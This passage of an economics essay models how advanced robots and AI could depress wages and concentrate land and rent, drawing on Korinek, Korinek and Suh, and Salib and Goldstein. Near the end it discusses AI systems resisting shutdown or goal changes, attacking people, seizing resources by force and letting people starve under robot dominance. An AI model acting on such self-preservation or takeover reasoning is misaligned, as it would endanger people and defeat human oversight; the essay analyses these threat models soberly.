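The effect of better robots on wages then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms exchange one input for another. With an elasticity of 2.5, firms raise the ratio of robots to people by 2.5 percent when robots become 1 percent cheaper relative to people. If the elasticity is infinite, robots and people are perfectly interchangeable, as in the additive production function. With the model's baseline numbers, better robots lower wages at first if the elasticity is above about 1.4.

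Berg and colleagues set the elasticity at 2.5 and triple the productivity of robots, with most of the gain arriving within 15 years. Conventional capital shrinks by 4 percent in the first five years because capitalists invest in robots instead. Wages stay below their starting level for about 20 years, until growth in conventional capital raises them. In the long run, wages are 24 percent higher and output is 71 percent higher, while the labour share has fallen from 61 to 44 percent.

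In a second version of the model, robots compete with workers for only some tasks. The period of low wages is often longer in this version, even though workers can move freely to the other tasks.

| Elasticity between robots and people | Rise in robot productivity | Years for which wages stay below their starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 27 |
| 5 | 200% | 38 |
| 10 | 50% | 142 |
| 20 | 20% | More than 283 |

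At an elasticity of 2.5, wages fall by 5.3 percent at the lowest point and eventually rise about 20 percent above their starting level. At an elasticity of 5, they fall by 20.6 percent and eventually rise by 71 percent. When robots are more interchangeable with people, wages therefore fall further and stay down longer before rising higher, and many workers won't live to see the gain. If robots can replace only unskilled workers, those workers' wages fall by 26 to 56 percent in the long run, while skilled workers' wages rise by 56 to 157 percent.

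If robots and people are perfectly interchangeable, human work can't become scarce, so wages never recover. Berg and colleagues find that wages end up permanently 13.4 percent lower after robot productivity rises by about two thirds, while capitalists' income grows without limit. This agrees with Hoon's result. Wages recover in the other cases because robots differ at least slightly from people, so human work becomes scarce as robots and machines multiply, and scarcity eventually raises its price.

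The model's optimistic long-run result therefore depends on people remaining at least a little distinctive, which nobody can measure for robots that don't exist yet. Berg and colleagues cite one estimate, based on computers and routine jobs in the United States, that the elasticity has risen from 2.5 to 3.3 since the late 1990s. This suggests closer substitution, but those computers could replace people in far fewer tasks than the robots in the models.

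### The comparison with horses

Working horses are the best-known example of a population that machines replaced in production, and Leontief compared them with workers decades ago. Kotlikoff, writing mainly about the United States, says that 25 million horses were working a century ago. He says fewer than 7 million horses remain, a fall of more than 70 percent, and almost none of them work. He gives no source for these figures and attributes the change to the combustion engine, so the figures reflect cars and lorries as well as tractors.

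The additive model describes what happened to horses fairly well. An engine did the same pulling for less upkeep, and a horse's marginal product fell below the cost of feeding it. Owners could then reduce the number of horses without starving any, by not breeding replacements. The remaining horses survive because people like them and choose to spend money on them, a factor the production function doesn't include. If robots controlled the division of output, people whose work no longer covered their subsistence would depend on robots in the same way.

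The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, can change jobs, own property and vote. Changing jobs doesn't help when robots are fully interchangeable with people, because robots can do the new job too. Owning property is a more serious answer. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still expect most people to become much better off because they also have investment income. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Restrepo similarly argues that even if scarce land pushed wages down, the total income from wages and land would rise, and people own the land.

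Both arguments work only while property rights hold, and votes help only while governments control the economy. These arguments are good reasons to reject the comparison for a society that people still run, but not for one under robot dominance.

### Evidence from labour markets

Industrial robots have replaced people in some factory work for decades, and the evidence on wages is mixed. Hoon summarises two of the best-known studies. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent and the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots raised wages and added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity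 growth.

Both findings could be correct. An industry that adopts robots may pay its remaining workers more, while the workers it displaces push down wages elsewhere in the same town. The local estimates are closer to what the additive model describes, because they include displaced workers. But the robots in both studies could do only a narrow range of tasks, so neither study tests what would happen if robots could do everything.

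Programming is a closer test for AI, since AI systems now write code that people used to write. Kotlikoff cites a Washington Post report that US employment of computer programmers had fallen to its lowest level in 45 years. This fits the prediction in *Robots Are Us* that demand for programmers eventually drops. The decline is weak evidence on its own, because programmers' employment can fall for reasons other than AI.

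*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, compares several projections of the economy to 2030. In the most extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. In the modest scenario, the differences are small. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and wages could still be higher than today's even if they are lower than they would have been without AI. In every scenario, employment shifts from cognitive occupations to the rest of the economy, where wages grow faster than they would have without AI.

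## Modelling production when people cannot be replaced

In the additive model, every extra robot reduces how much an extra person adds to production. If robots need human work, an extra person instead adds more as robots multiply, because people become scarcer relative to robots. How long this lasts depends on how the model makes people indispensable.

### Forms of indispensability

Production in fixed proportions is the strictest form. Suppose that every ten robots need one human operator:

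$$Y = \min(10L_h,\; L_m).$$

With five operators, 50 robots produce 50 units, and another 50 robots add nothing. Without operators, output is zero. Economists call this relationship a Leontief function. It puts people in a strong position only while operators are scarce, because a sixth operator for the same 50 robots would add nothing.

A softer form multiplies the two populations:

$$Y = L_h^{\beta}\,L_m^{1-\beta},$$

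with β between 0 and 1. Output is still zero without people, but robots can make up for the loss of nearly all of them. If β is 1/2 and the number of people falls by 99 percent, a hundredfold increase in robots restores output. Production then always needs somebody, but it may not need many.

People can also be indispensable because of a single task, such as running the ovens in the bakery that needed a baker. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". In their model, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if machines do everything else in infinite quantities.

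The elasticity of substitution, σ, connects these cases. If σ is 0.5 and robots become 10 percent cheaper relative to people, firms use only about 5 percent more robots per person. A production function with a constant elasticity is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 L_h^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac12 L_m^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

The production function approaches fixed proportions as σ approaches 0 and the multiplicative form as σ approaches 1. With the number of people held at 1, output is as follows.

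| σ | 1 robot | 10 robots | 100 robots | 100 robots, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 25 |

When σ is 0.5, output approaches 2 as robots are added but never reaches it, because human work limits production. In a competitive market, the wage rises from 0.5 with one robot to 1.96 with 100, when people receive 99 percent of output. When σ is 2, people are useful but robots could produce output without them, and with 100 robots their share of output falls to 9 percent.

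The labour share can fall without wages falling. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy that also has ordinary physical capital, and finds that more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above 1, but lowers the wage only if it is above about 3. Berg and colleagues found a wage threshold of about 1.4, so the threshold depends on the rest of the model.

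Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is around 0.4 to 0.5, which would be well within the range where people are indispensable. However, the estimate describes machines that could do only some tasks, and robots that could do the rest would change the elasticity.

### When only some tasks need people

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work down into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. In the paper, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can. At any time, machines can do the tasks below some level of complexity, and only people can do those above it. The level rises steadily as computing improves. The tasks are complements, meaning that σ between them is below 1.

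Let φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. If σ is 0.5 and people are still scarce, output in suitable units is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\varphi^2}{L_m} + \dfrac{(1-\varphi)^2}{L_h}}.$$

People are scarce as long as there are more than φ/(1 − φ) machines per person. With one person and ten machines, the formula gives these results.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
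| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage rises at first because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where too little human work had been limiting output. It then falls as people crowd into too few tasks. Once machines can do about 91 percent of tasks, some people have to work on tasks that machines also do, and everyone earns what a machine adds to output.

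Production still needs people at that point. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks and everybody stops working, output falls to zero. But if almost half of the people stop, output falls by only about 4 percent, because those who remain can fill all the human-only tasks. Production can therefore need people as a group even when wages are low, and that need doesn't guarantee any one person a living. Robots in control of this economy would need to keep roughly half of its people working.

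The long-run outcome depends on whether automation reduces the number of tasks that need people faster than investment in more machines makes people scarce again. Korinek and Suh consider two possible outcomes.

In one case, the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, so some tasks always remain for people. With the values used in the simulations, the number of machines eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Wages then grow forever if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. This is what a "thick enough tail" of hard tasks means. Wages grow fastest when the share shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there, even though some tasks still require people. In the scenario meant to resemble the past century, the share shrinks by 1 percent a year and wages grow by about 2 percent.

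In the other, task complexity has an upper limit, as it would if people can do only what a finite brain can compute. Machines can then eventually do every task, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five, the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. Wages in these simulations fall to a little over a third of their starting level, so whether people could live on them depends on how rich they were to begin with.

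Wages could also collapse temporarily. If AI quickly takes over most tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages fall until investment catches up, and start growing again after about nine years. A Malthusian population with no other income could shrink considerably in that time.

The hopeful case fails when production also depends on factors in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. If these account for 10 percent of production, their scarcity eventually limits investment while automation continues. In the scenario that resembles the past century, wages then peak after about ten years, and people stop being scarce after about 25. Korinek and Suh prove that this always happens if automation keeps approaching completion, however thick the tail of hard tasks. This result is the most troubling in the paper for anyone who expects hard tasks to protect people, because every real economy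 has fixed factors. Automated research could delay the decline in wages by raising the productivity of everything, including human work.

People also differ in the tasks they can do. When Korinek and Suh include these differences, a shrinking group of highly skilled people can earn ever more, while machines replace everyone else. A model with one population of identical people cannot represent this outcome.

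Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, reach a similar threshold. Machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human-only tasks each year, and so approach full automation without ever reaching it. Labour keeps a stable share of income if

$$\theta < (1-\sigma)\,r,$$

where *r* is the return on machines in a fully automated economy, after subtracting wear and savers' impatience. If σ is 0.5 and *r* is 10 percent, the threshold is 5 percent a year. Faster automation sends the whole of income to the owners of capital in the long run.

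Their rough calibration puts the United States below the threshold. It uses estimates that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024, when he expected AI to have only modest effects over the following decade. Anyone who expects faster automation can accept the formula but still reject this reassuring result.

### How much a few human tasks can hold back

Jones and Tonetti use American history to show how strongly the remaining human tasks limit output. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, about 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, because better machines helped mainly by taking over work that people used to do.

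The historical result depends on a list of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got the list by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". The general argument holds even if the 87 percent figure is far from correct.

In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American business generally. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes grow without limit around 2060. Even then, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links can also increase danger, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. People who controlled such a link could in principle stop robots' production too.

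Coey (2026), *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists forecast much less growth from AI than AI researchers do mainly because they take these bottlenecks more seriously. For a model of robot dominance, the disagreement is about how long robots would need people. Both sides could agree that a society of robots would grow much faster once it no longer needed people.

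### Work that growth requires

Restrepo's result that wages end up tied to the cost of computing power starts from a distinction between two kinds of work. Work is a "bottleneck" if output cannot keep growing unless that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Work is "supplementary" if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work is fixed and its price remains bounded. Restrepo gives energy production, logistics, science and infrastructure maintenance as likely bottlenecks, and examples such as crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work for supplementary work.

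In this model, computers eventually take on work in every bottleneck. Suppose computers produced only energy and people did all the logistics. Energy output would grow with computing power while logistics stayed the same size, so extra energy would soon be almost useless. The economy would then gain by moving some computing power into logistics. Only supplementary work can stay entirely with people, because a fixed amount of it doesn't limit the rest of the economy.

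Restrepo's premises rule out tasks that will always need a person, so the argument can't refute the belief that a particular task will. It shows that if no such task exists, a task's importance to the economy gives no lasting protection to the people who do it, because that importance makes the task worth automating.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, look for the conditions under which labour would keep a share of income in an economy with many industries, one of which makes robots. The central condition is self-replication, which means that machines and robots must be able to make more robots without people, at a bounded cost.

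In Ray and Mookherjee's example, the robot industry combines machines and work with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and one robot does a fraction ν of a person's work. With unlimited machines, the industry's output is twice the work put in, so a robot working there yields 2ν robots' worth of services. If ν is above 1/2, robots can more than replace themselves. This resembles Zaccone and colleagues' threshold of one successor per robot, although Ray and Mookherjee derive theirs from costs.

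If ν is 1/2 or less, robot production needs people, so the price of robots rises with wages and automation is never profitable. In the example, nobody makes robots and labour keeps half of national income forever. If ν is above 1/2 and some households save enough, the labour share falls towards zero. Raising ν, which measures what robots can do in a single industry, from 0.49 to 0.51 can therefore change how income is distributed across the whole economy.

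Consumer demand can also help labour keep its share. Workers can move to industries that robots haven't yet entered, but this sustains their share only if consumers spend a growing share of their income there as they get richer. In some industries, such as live music or hand-made pottery, a human contribution may be part of what people are buying. The labour share then can't exceed the share of spending that goes to such goods. These goods become more expensive as wages rise, so their share of spending could shrink to zero if consumers respond strongly to price. Wages may still grow without limit while the labour share vanishes, as long as there are always jobs in which people are far better than robots.

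### Indispensable to whom?

Economic models of automation usually measure output by its value to human consumers, so a priest, a judge or a potter can be indispensable because people refuse a robot substitute. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. But keeping them reduces output. In their simulation of a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

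That protection disappears under robot dominance unless robots value human work. If the robots that control the division of output want only electricity, chips, spare parts and more robots, they have no reason to pay for human judges or hand-made bowls. Even Restrepo's list of bottlenecks includes feeding and sheltering people, which would not limit the production of anything these robots need.

A modeller can deal with this by splitting output into goods for people and goods for robots. The test is whether the robots' goods would run out without human work. A technician who repairs power stations might pass this test, but a musician would fail it, however much audiences paid. Ray and Mookherjee's conditions about consumers' tastes no longer apply, while their self-replication condition becomes more important because it concerns what robots need to maintain their numbers.

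Robots could need some people indirectly. Technicians need food, medical care and someone to raise and teach the next generation of technicians, and if only people can provide these things, robots also need farmers, nurses and teachers. Robots could then depend on many more people than those who work on machines, but still on far fewer than eight billion. A model in which robots need human work should therefore specify how large a human population they need.

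### What people still do in highly automated workplaces

Factories come closest to production without people. In theory, a "dark factory" runs without people and therefore without lights (*The last one turns off the lights*, Hannover Messe, 2025). In practice, such factories keep a small staff to supervise the machines and fix problems, as Ars Technica (2026) explains in *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers*. The Japanese company Fanuc has run one since 2001, and robots do most of the work of building its robot arms.

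Robots build other robots at Fanuc's factory, but the chips, motors, metals and electricity they need come from elsewhere. Self-replication in Ray and Mookherjee's sense covers the whole supply chain. If the steps in that chain are complements, automating final assembly does little to reduce robot production's dependence on people while miners, chip engineers and electricians still do other steps.

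The rest of the chain still needs many people. Driverless trucks have carried ore in Australian mines for more than a decade, but people supervise them from control rooms and maintain them. People also repair power lines after storms. In large chip plants, machines carry silicon wafers from one process to the next, but people install and repair the equipment. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot humanoïde Atlas de Boston Dynamics sera testé dans une usine* (2026), GlobalFoundries will test the humanoid robot Atlas in a chip plant from early 2027 and would be the first chipmaker to do so.

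Humanoids matter here because they might take over the irregular work that fixed machines leave to people. Pilot projects so far have mostly given them regular work. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a robot called Figure 02 loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It did only this task, in a space that BMW had prepared for it, while people nearby moved between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. The carmaker Renault, which already uses 11,000 conventional robots, calls human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable. It also plans to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later.

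Speed also limits humanoid robots. About a dozen humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings handle parts with a success rate above 98 percent, but they take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, while a skilled worker needs about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The same article puts humanoids at least eight years away from wiring, welding and painting in car production. Conventional robot arms already do much of the welding and painting, so the forecast understates what machines as a whole can do.

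A humanoid at a Siemens plant in Germany moved about 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours and completed over 90 percent of its tasks, according to Banker.bg's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). One failure in ten would be far too many in a workplace where nobody can step in. Larger deployments are planned but still conditional. The logistics company GXO aims to have up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses within four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

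These cases suggest that robots still depend on people to maintain them, handle exceptions and run much of the supply chain, though they don't show that this dependence is permanent.

### Telling "indispensable" from "not yet automated"

The fact that people still do a job is weak evidence that only people can do it. A factory may employ people to load parts because it changes products often and reprogramming a fixed arm costs more than their wages. Robots could replace these workers if necessary.

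Wages help to show whether people are essential to a task or just cheaper than machines. If the task truly limits output and only people can do it, their pay should keep rising as the number of machines grows. If people do it only because they are cheap, their pay can't rise above the cost of using a machine instead. This test works only where employers compete for workers, so it would have to be done before robot dominance.

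A more direct test is to run a dark factory, a mine or a section of a power grid without staff, under safe conditions, and record how long it runs and what stops it. A single run would show little. If the same plant ran unattended for a day one year, a week the next and a month the year after, its need for staff would look temporary. If it always stopped for the same kind of fault despite years of effort to automate the repair, the case for a lasting bottleneck would be much stronger.

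A robot's failure in a test can be misleading about whether a task needs people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results that the company Figure published in September 2026 for its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, against 9 percent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Someone who had tested only the weaker version might have concluded that housework needs people, when the robot just lacked data. Even with that data, the robots are still far from reliable at housework.

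People or robots also have an incentive to remove scarcity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as they collect data about it. When tasks are complements, the tasks with the least data hold back the rest, so investment flows towards them and automation eventually becomes complete. When tasks are easy to substitute for one another, investment can keep flowing to tasks that machines already do well, and automation may stop at a small set of tasks. Complementarity therefore makes people's work more valuable today, but it also gives investors more reason to replace them.

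Human brains also give us reason to doubt that any purely productive task will always need people. They do every such task with finite matter and energy, so no known law of physics rules out a machine that does the same. Such a machine could still be too expensive or take centuries to develop. For most models of robot dominance, it is therefore safer to let the share of human-only tasks decline over time, and to vary the speed of the decline, than to fix the share at zero or a positive number.

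## Dividing output by ownership of land, energy and machines

Income can come from work or from rent, the payment that owners of a fixed factor, such as land or energy, collect for its use. In January 2018 Korinek presented a model in which both people and robots can collect rent. It combines two Malthusian populations with the additive production function, in which land is the fixed factor. Korinek uses it to determine how many people and robots can live off the output.

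### How many people and robots the land can support

In a steady state, output exactly covers the upkeep of both populations:

$$s_h L_h + s_m L_m = T^{\alpha}\,(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}.$$

One person's upkeep is *s<sub>h</sub>* and one robot's is *s<sub>m</sub>*. As before, *T* is land, *L* is the size of each population and *A* is the work one member does. Many combinations of people and robots satisfy the equation. Korinek's "Malthusian frontier" is the set of efficient combinations, in which one population can grow only if the other shrinks.

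Suppose that α is 1/2 and that *T*, *A<sub>h</sub>*, *s<sub>h</sub>* and *s<sub>m</sub>* are all 1. The equation becomes

$$L_h + L_m = \sqrt{L_h + A_m L_m}.$$

Without robots, the number of people must equal its own square root, so the land supports one unit of people, where a unit could be a billion. The same land could instead support *A<sub>m</sub>* units of robots and no people, which is four units if each robot does the work of four people.

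Robots can also raise the number of people the land supports, provided that each robot produces more than its upkeep. In an economy without robots, the first robot would add (1 − α)*A<sub>m</sub>*(*A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub>*)<sup>−α</sup> to output. The steady state makes the last factor equal to *s<sub>h</sub>*/*A<sub>h</sub>*, so the robot covers its upkeep if

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_m}{s_m} > \frac{A_h}{s_h}.$$

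Each fraction measures work per unit of upkeep. The factor 1 − α makes the condition harder for robots to meet, because a robot must cover its upkeep from the output it adds, while people who own the land live on their average output. Extra work on the same land adds less than the average. In the example, robots meet the condition only if *A<sub>m</sub>* is above 2. If *A<sub>m</sub>* is 1.5, a robot does more work than a person for the same upkeep, but the first robot adds only 0.75 to output and uses up 1. Every robot then reduces the number of people the land can support.

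Above the threshold, people gain from extra robots until the last robot adds just enough output to cover its own upkeep. When *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4, this happens at an output of 2. That output supports a combined human and robot population of 2, and producing it takes four units of work. The only mix that meets both requirements is 1.33 people and 0.67 robots. Korinek calls this end of the frontier the Malthusian maximum for humans.

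| Work done by one robot (*A<sub>m</sub>*) | Human maximum | Robot maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 person, no robots | 2 robots, no people |
| 4 | 1.33 people, 0.67 robots | 4 robots, no people |
| 10 | 2.78 people, 2.22 robots | 10 robots, no people |
| 100 | 25.3 people, 24.7 robots | 100 robots, no people |

Everyone in the table lives at subsistence because both populations are Malthusian. If people owned everything and their population stayed at one unit, each person would have an income of 1.25 units when *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4 and about 25 units when it is 100.

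The robot maximum includes no people because people would use up more output than they add. When *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4, the first person added to an all-robot economy would raise output by 0.125 and use up 1. Robots that wanted to maximise their own numbers would keep people only if people did more than twice as much work per unit of upkeep as robots. Korinek also argues that an economy does not need human customers, because in an all-robot economy the robots' upkeep supplies all the demand.

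### What each side has to own

How rent is divided determines which point on the frontier the economy reaches. At the human maximum with *A<sub>m</sub>* at 4, output is 2 and half of it is rent. Each robot earns 1, just enough to cover its upkeep. Each person earns a wage of only 0.25, but all the rent goes to people, which brings them up to subsistence.

Korinek says this outcome can mean either that people own everything, including the robots, or that the robots are "emancipated but broke". The two readings are equivalent because a robot that earns only its upkeep leaves nothing for an owner.

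This limits a popular remedy for automation. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* recommends that workers own part of the capital that replaces them, for instance through shares in the companies they work for. While robots are scarce, a worker whose job and pay go to a robot is better off if she owns it and worse off if somebody else does. But in Korinek's steady state, robots have multiplied until they earn no more than their upkeep, and only land still provides an income. Shares in a company would keep their value if the company also owned land or energy supplies.

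At the robot maximum, robots collect all the rent, and people get only a wage that is too low to live on. At points in between, people and robots share ownership of the land. Setting *L<sub>h</sub>* to 1 in the steady-state equation gives *A<sub>m</sub>* − 2 robots and an output of *A<sub>m</sub>* − 1. When *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4, output is 3 and rent is 1.5. The wage is 1/(2 × 3), or about 0.17, so people need another 0.83 from rent to keep one unit of people alive. That is 56 percent of all rent, so they must own 56 percent of the land.

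| Work done by one robot (*A<sub>m</sub>*) | Robots | Output | Wage | Share of land people must own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.06 | 21% |
| 100 | 98 | 99 | 0.005 | 2% |

The required share falls because rent grows with output while subsistence stays at 1. By the last row, wages contribute almost nothing, so people's subsistence depends almost entirely on whether they still own that 2 percent.

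### When human numbers fall to zero

Korinek then allows for many goods and for other production functions, and lets the productivity of robots grow without limit. The resulting proposition has the title "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population". It holds that both the marginal product of human work and the number of people tend to zero, with three exceptions:

- People stay at the human maximum, which means that robots have no property rights.
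- Robots have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods people consume.
- Human work is essential for something that robots can't do without.

The exception about fixed factors would apply if, for example, robots ran on desert sunlight and people lived off rain-fed farmland. It is hard to satisfy because people and robots both need energy, and the exception fails if they share even one fixed factor. The exception about human work is the same indispensability condition as before, limited to goods that robots need.

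The exception about property rights seems stricter than it needs to be, because people in the one-good example don't have to own everything to survive. If they keep 2 percent of the land while *A<sub>m</sub>* rises from 100 to 1,000, their number rises from 1 to about 10. Their numbers tend to zero only if their share of the land shrinks faster than rent grows. With many goods, they could also die out because the goods they need become expensive relative to the rent they receive.

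Korinek states the proposition without deriving it, but suggests how people's share could shrink. Robots might save more than people, because they are more productive or more patient, and buy up the land. Clever robots might also extract what Korinek calls agency rents, as managers can when they know more about a company than its shareholders do. In September 2018, Korinek added ways robots could gain resources outside the market, including using force and exploiting less intelligent owners. Computer viruses are an existing example, since they use computing power that nobody agreed to give them.

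### Whether a small share is enough

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that even a tiny fraction of an astronomically large output would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) disputes this. Output might grow enormously in online services, for example, while food remained limited by the environment. If other uses competed for the land and energy that food requires, food prices would rise, and a small share of output would buy very little food. Pueyo cites the role of biofuels, which competed with food, in recent famines.

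The land-share example supports Bostrom only because of an assumption that Pueyo denies. The example has one good, so food can't become expensive relative to anything else. Robots can also raise the land's output without limit. One unit of people working alone produces 1 unit of output from all the land, while the same people and 98 robots, each doing the work of 100 people, produce 99. If food followed this pattern, 2 percent of the land would be more than enough.

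Crops need sunlight and water, however, and more work can't increase their yield a hundredfold. At the opposite extreme, robots add nothing to food production and people have to live off what they grow on their own land. With the numbers in the example, people's 2 percent of the land feeds only 2 percent of them, and the other 98 percent die. The real outcome probably lies between these extremes, depending on whether robots can make food as abundant as other goods. Factories that made food from electricity would relieve the shortage of farmland, but people and robots would then compete for the electricity.

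People as a group can have a large enough share while most of them have nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (late 2025), Trammell and Patel argued that once capital can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong, without intervention, to those of the wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, who save the most and invest for the highest long-run returns. Korinek's model leaves out this problem because it treats people as a single owner. When *A<sub>m</sub>* is 100, a person without land has only a wage of half a percent of subsistence, however rich the human landowners are.

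### Three remedies

Korinek regards the scarcity of fixed factors as what endangers humanity, and lists three policies against this danger: a subsistence income, a human reservation, and steering technological progress.

A subsistence income would be a regular payment that covers what people need to live. In the example, topping up the wages of one unit of people to that level takes 28 percent of output when *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4, but 1 percent when it is 100. Korinek notes that technology might also reduce the amount people need. The payment would have to keep up with food and energy prices, or the increases Pueyo describes would make it worthless.

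People who live on such payments don't control what produces them. Epoch AI's *controlling the capital after agi* compares a basic income with a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a whole country, and universal basic capital, which gives assets to individuals. Both alternatives give people more control. A democratically run fund that used its votes as a large shareholder might influence companies more than millions of small owners voting separately could.

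A human reservation would give people restricted property rights, for example to land that they could use but not sell. Without this restriction, owners short of money might sell their land piece by piece, since robots could outbid people for almost any plot. If people used their own robots to work the reserved land, one unit of people would need 75 percent of all land when *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4, 36 percent when it is 10 and 4 percent when it is 100. People would need less land if they rented it out, because robots would crowd onto it and bid up the rent, but people on a reservation wouldn't depend on robots to pay that rent.

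Korinek's last option is to steer technological progress. In the model, the most useful innovations would save land and energy, lower the cost of keeping a person alive, or make human work more productive. Research that only makes robots better at replacing people moves the economy towards the conditions of the proposition.

All three policies need somebody who can enforce them. While people govern, they can tax land, reserve it and direct research. Under robot dominance, the robots decide how much subsistence income to pay and how long to stay off the reserved land.

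### Whether robots should own property

In Korinek's model, people do best at the human maximum, where robots own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that keeping capable AI systems from owning anything would be dangerous. They mean systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and are powerful enough to threaten people but not certain to win. Under current law, such a system belongs to a company, which can switch it off or change its goals at will. The system could then pursue its goals only by resisting, and people would have reason to strike first.

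Salib and Goldstein express the conflict as a game with illustrative payoffs.

| | Robots attack | Robots hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, robots 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, robots 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and receive 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because no court would be left to enforce the treaty after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve it either. That right benefits AI systems only at people's expense, so the systems would expect people to withdraw it.

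Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power for a vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. Both sides would then have a reason to keep trading.

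This result depends on how much the robots value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only mean that more trades are needed. But with enough discounting, the result no longer holds. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, all future trades together are worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 percent. With a trade every day, robots could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a year, they would have to be almost perfectly patient. Robots' patience therefore helps people here, although in Korinek's model it helps robots buy up the land.

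Even without discounting, peace isn't guaranteed, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein answer that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible, but in both cases each side had useful things to trade and neither could replace the other's work.

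People can keep trading with robots only if they still have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain how they could. An AI system that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because its chips would be worth more in other uses and people don't need chips to live. It could pay them with spare energy. If it were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

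In both models, people are in danger when robots compete for something that people need to survive. The models differ on how long that competition would last. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI system could end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would again be the limit. In Korinek's model, robots multiply until some fixed factor stops them, so easing the energy shortage only makes land run short sooner.

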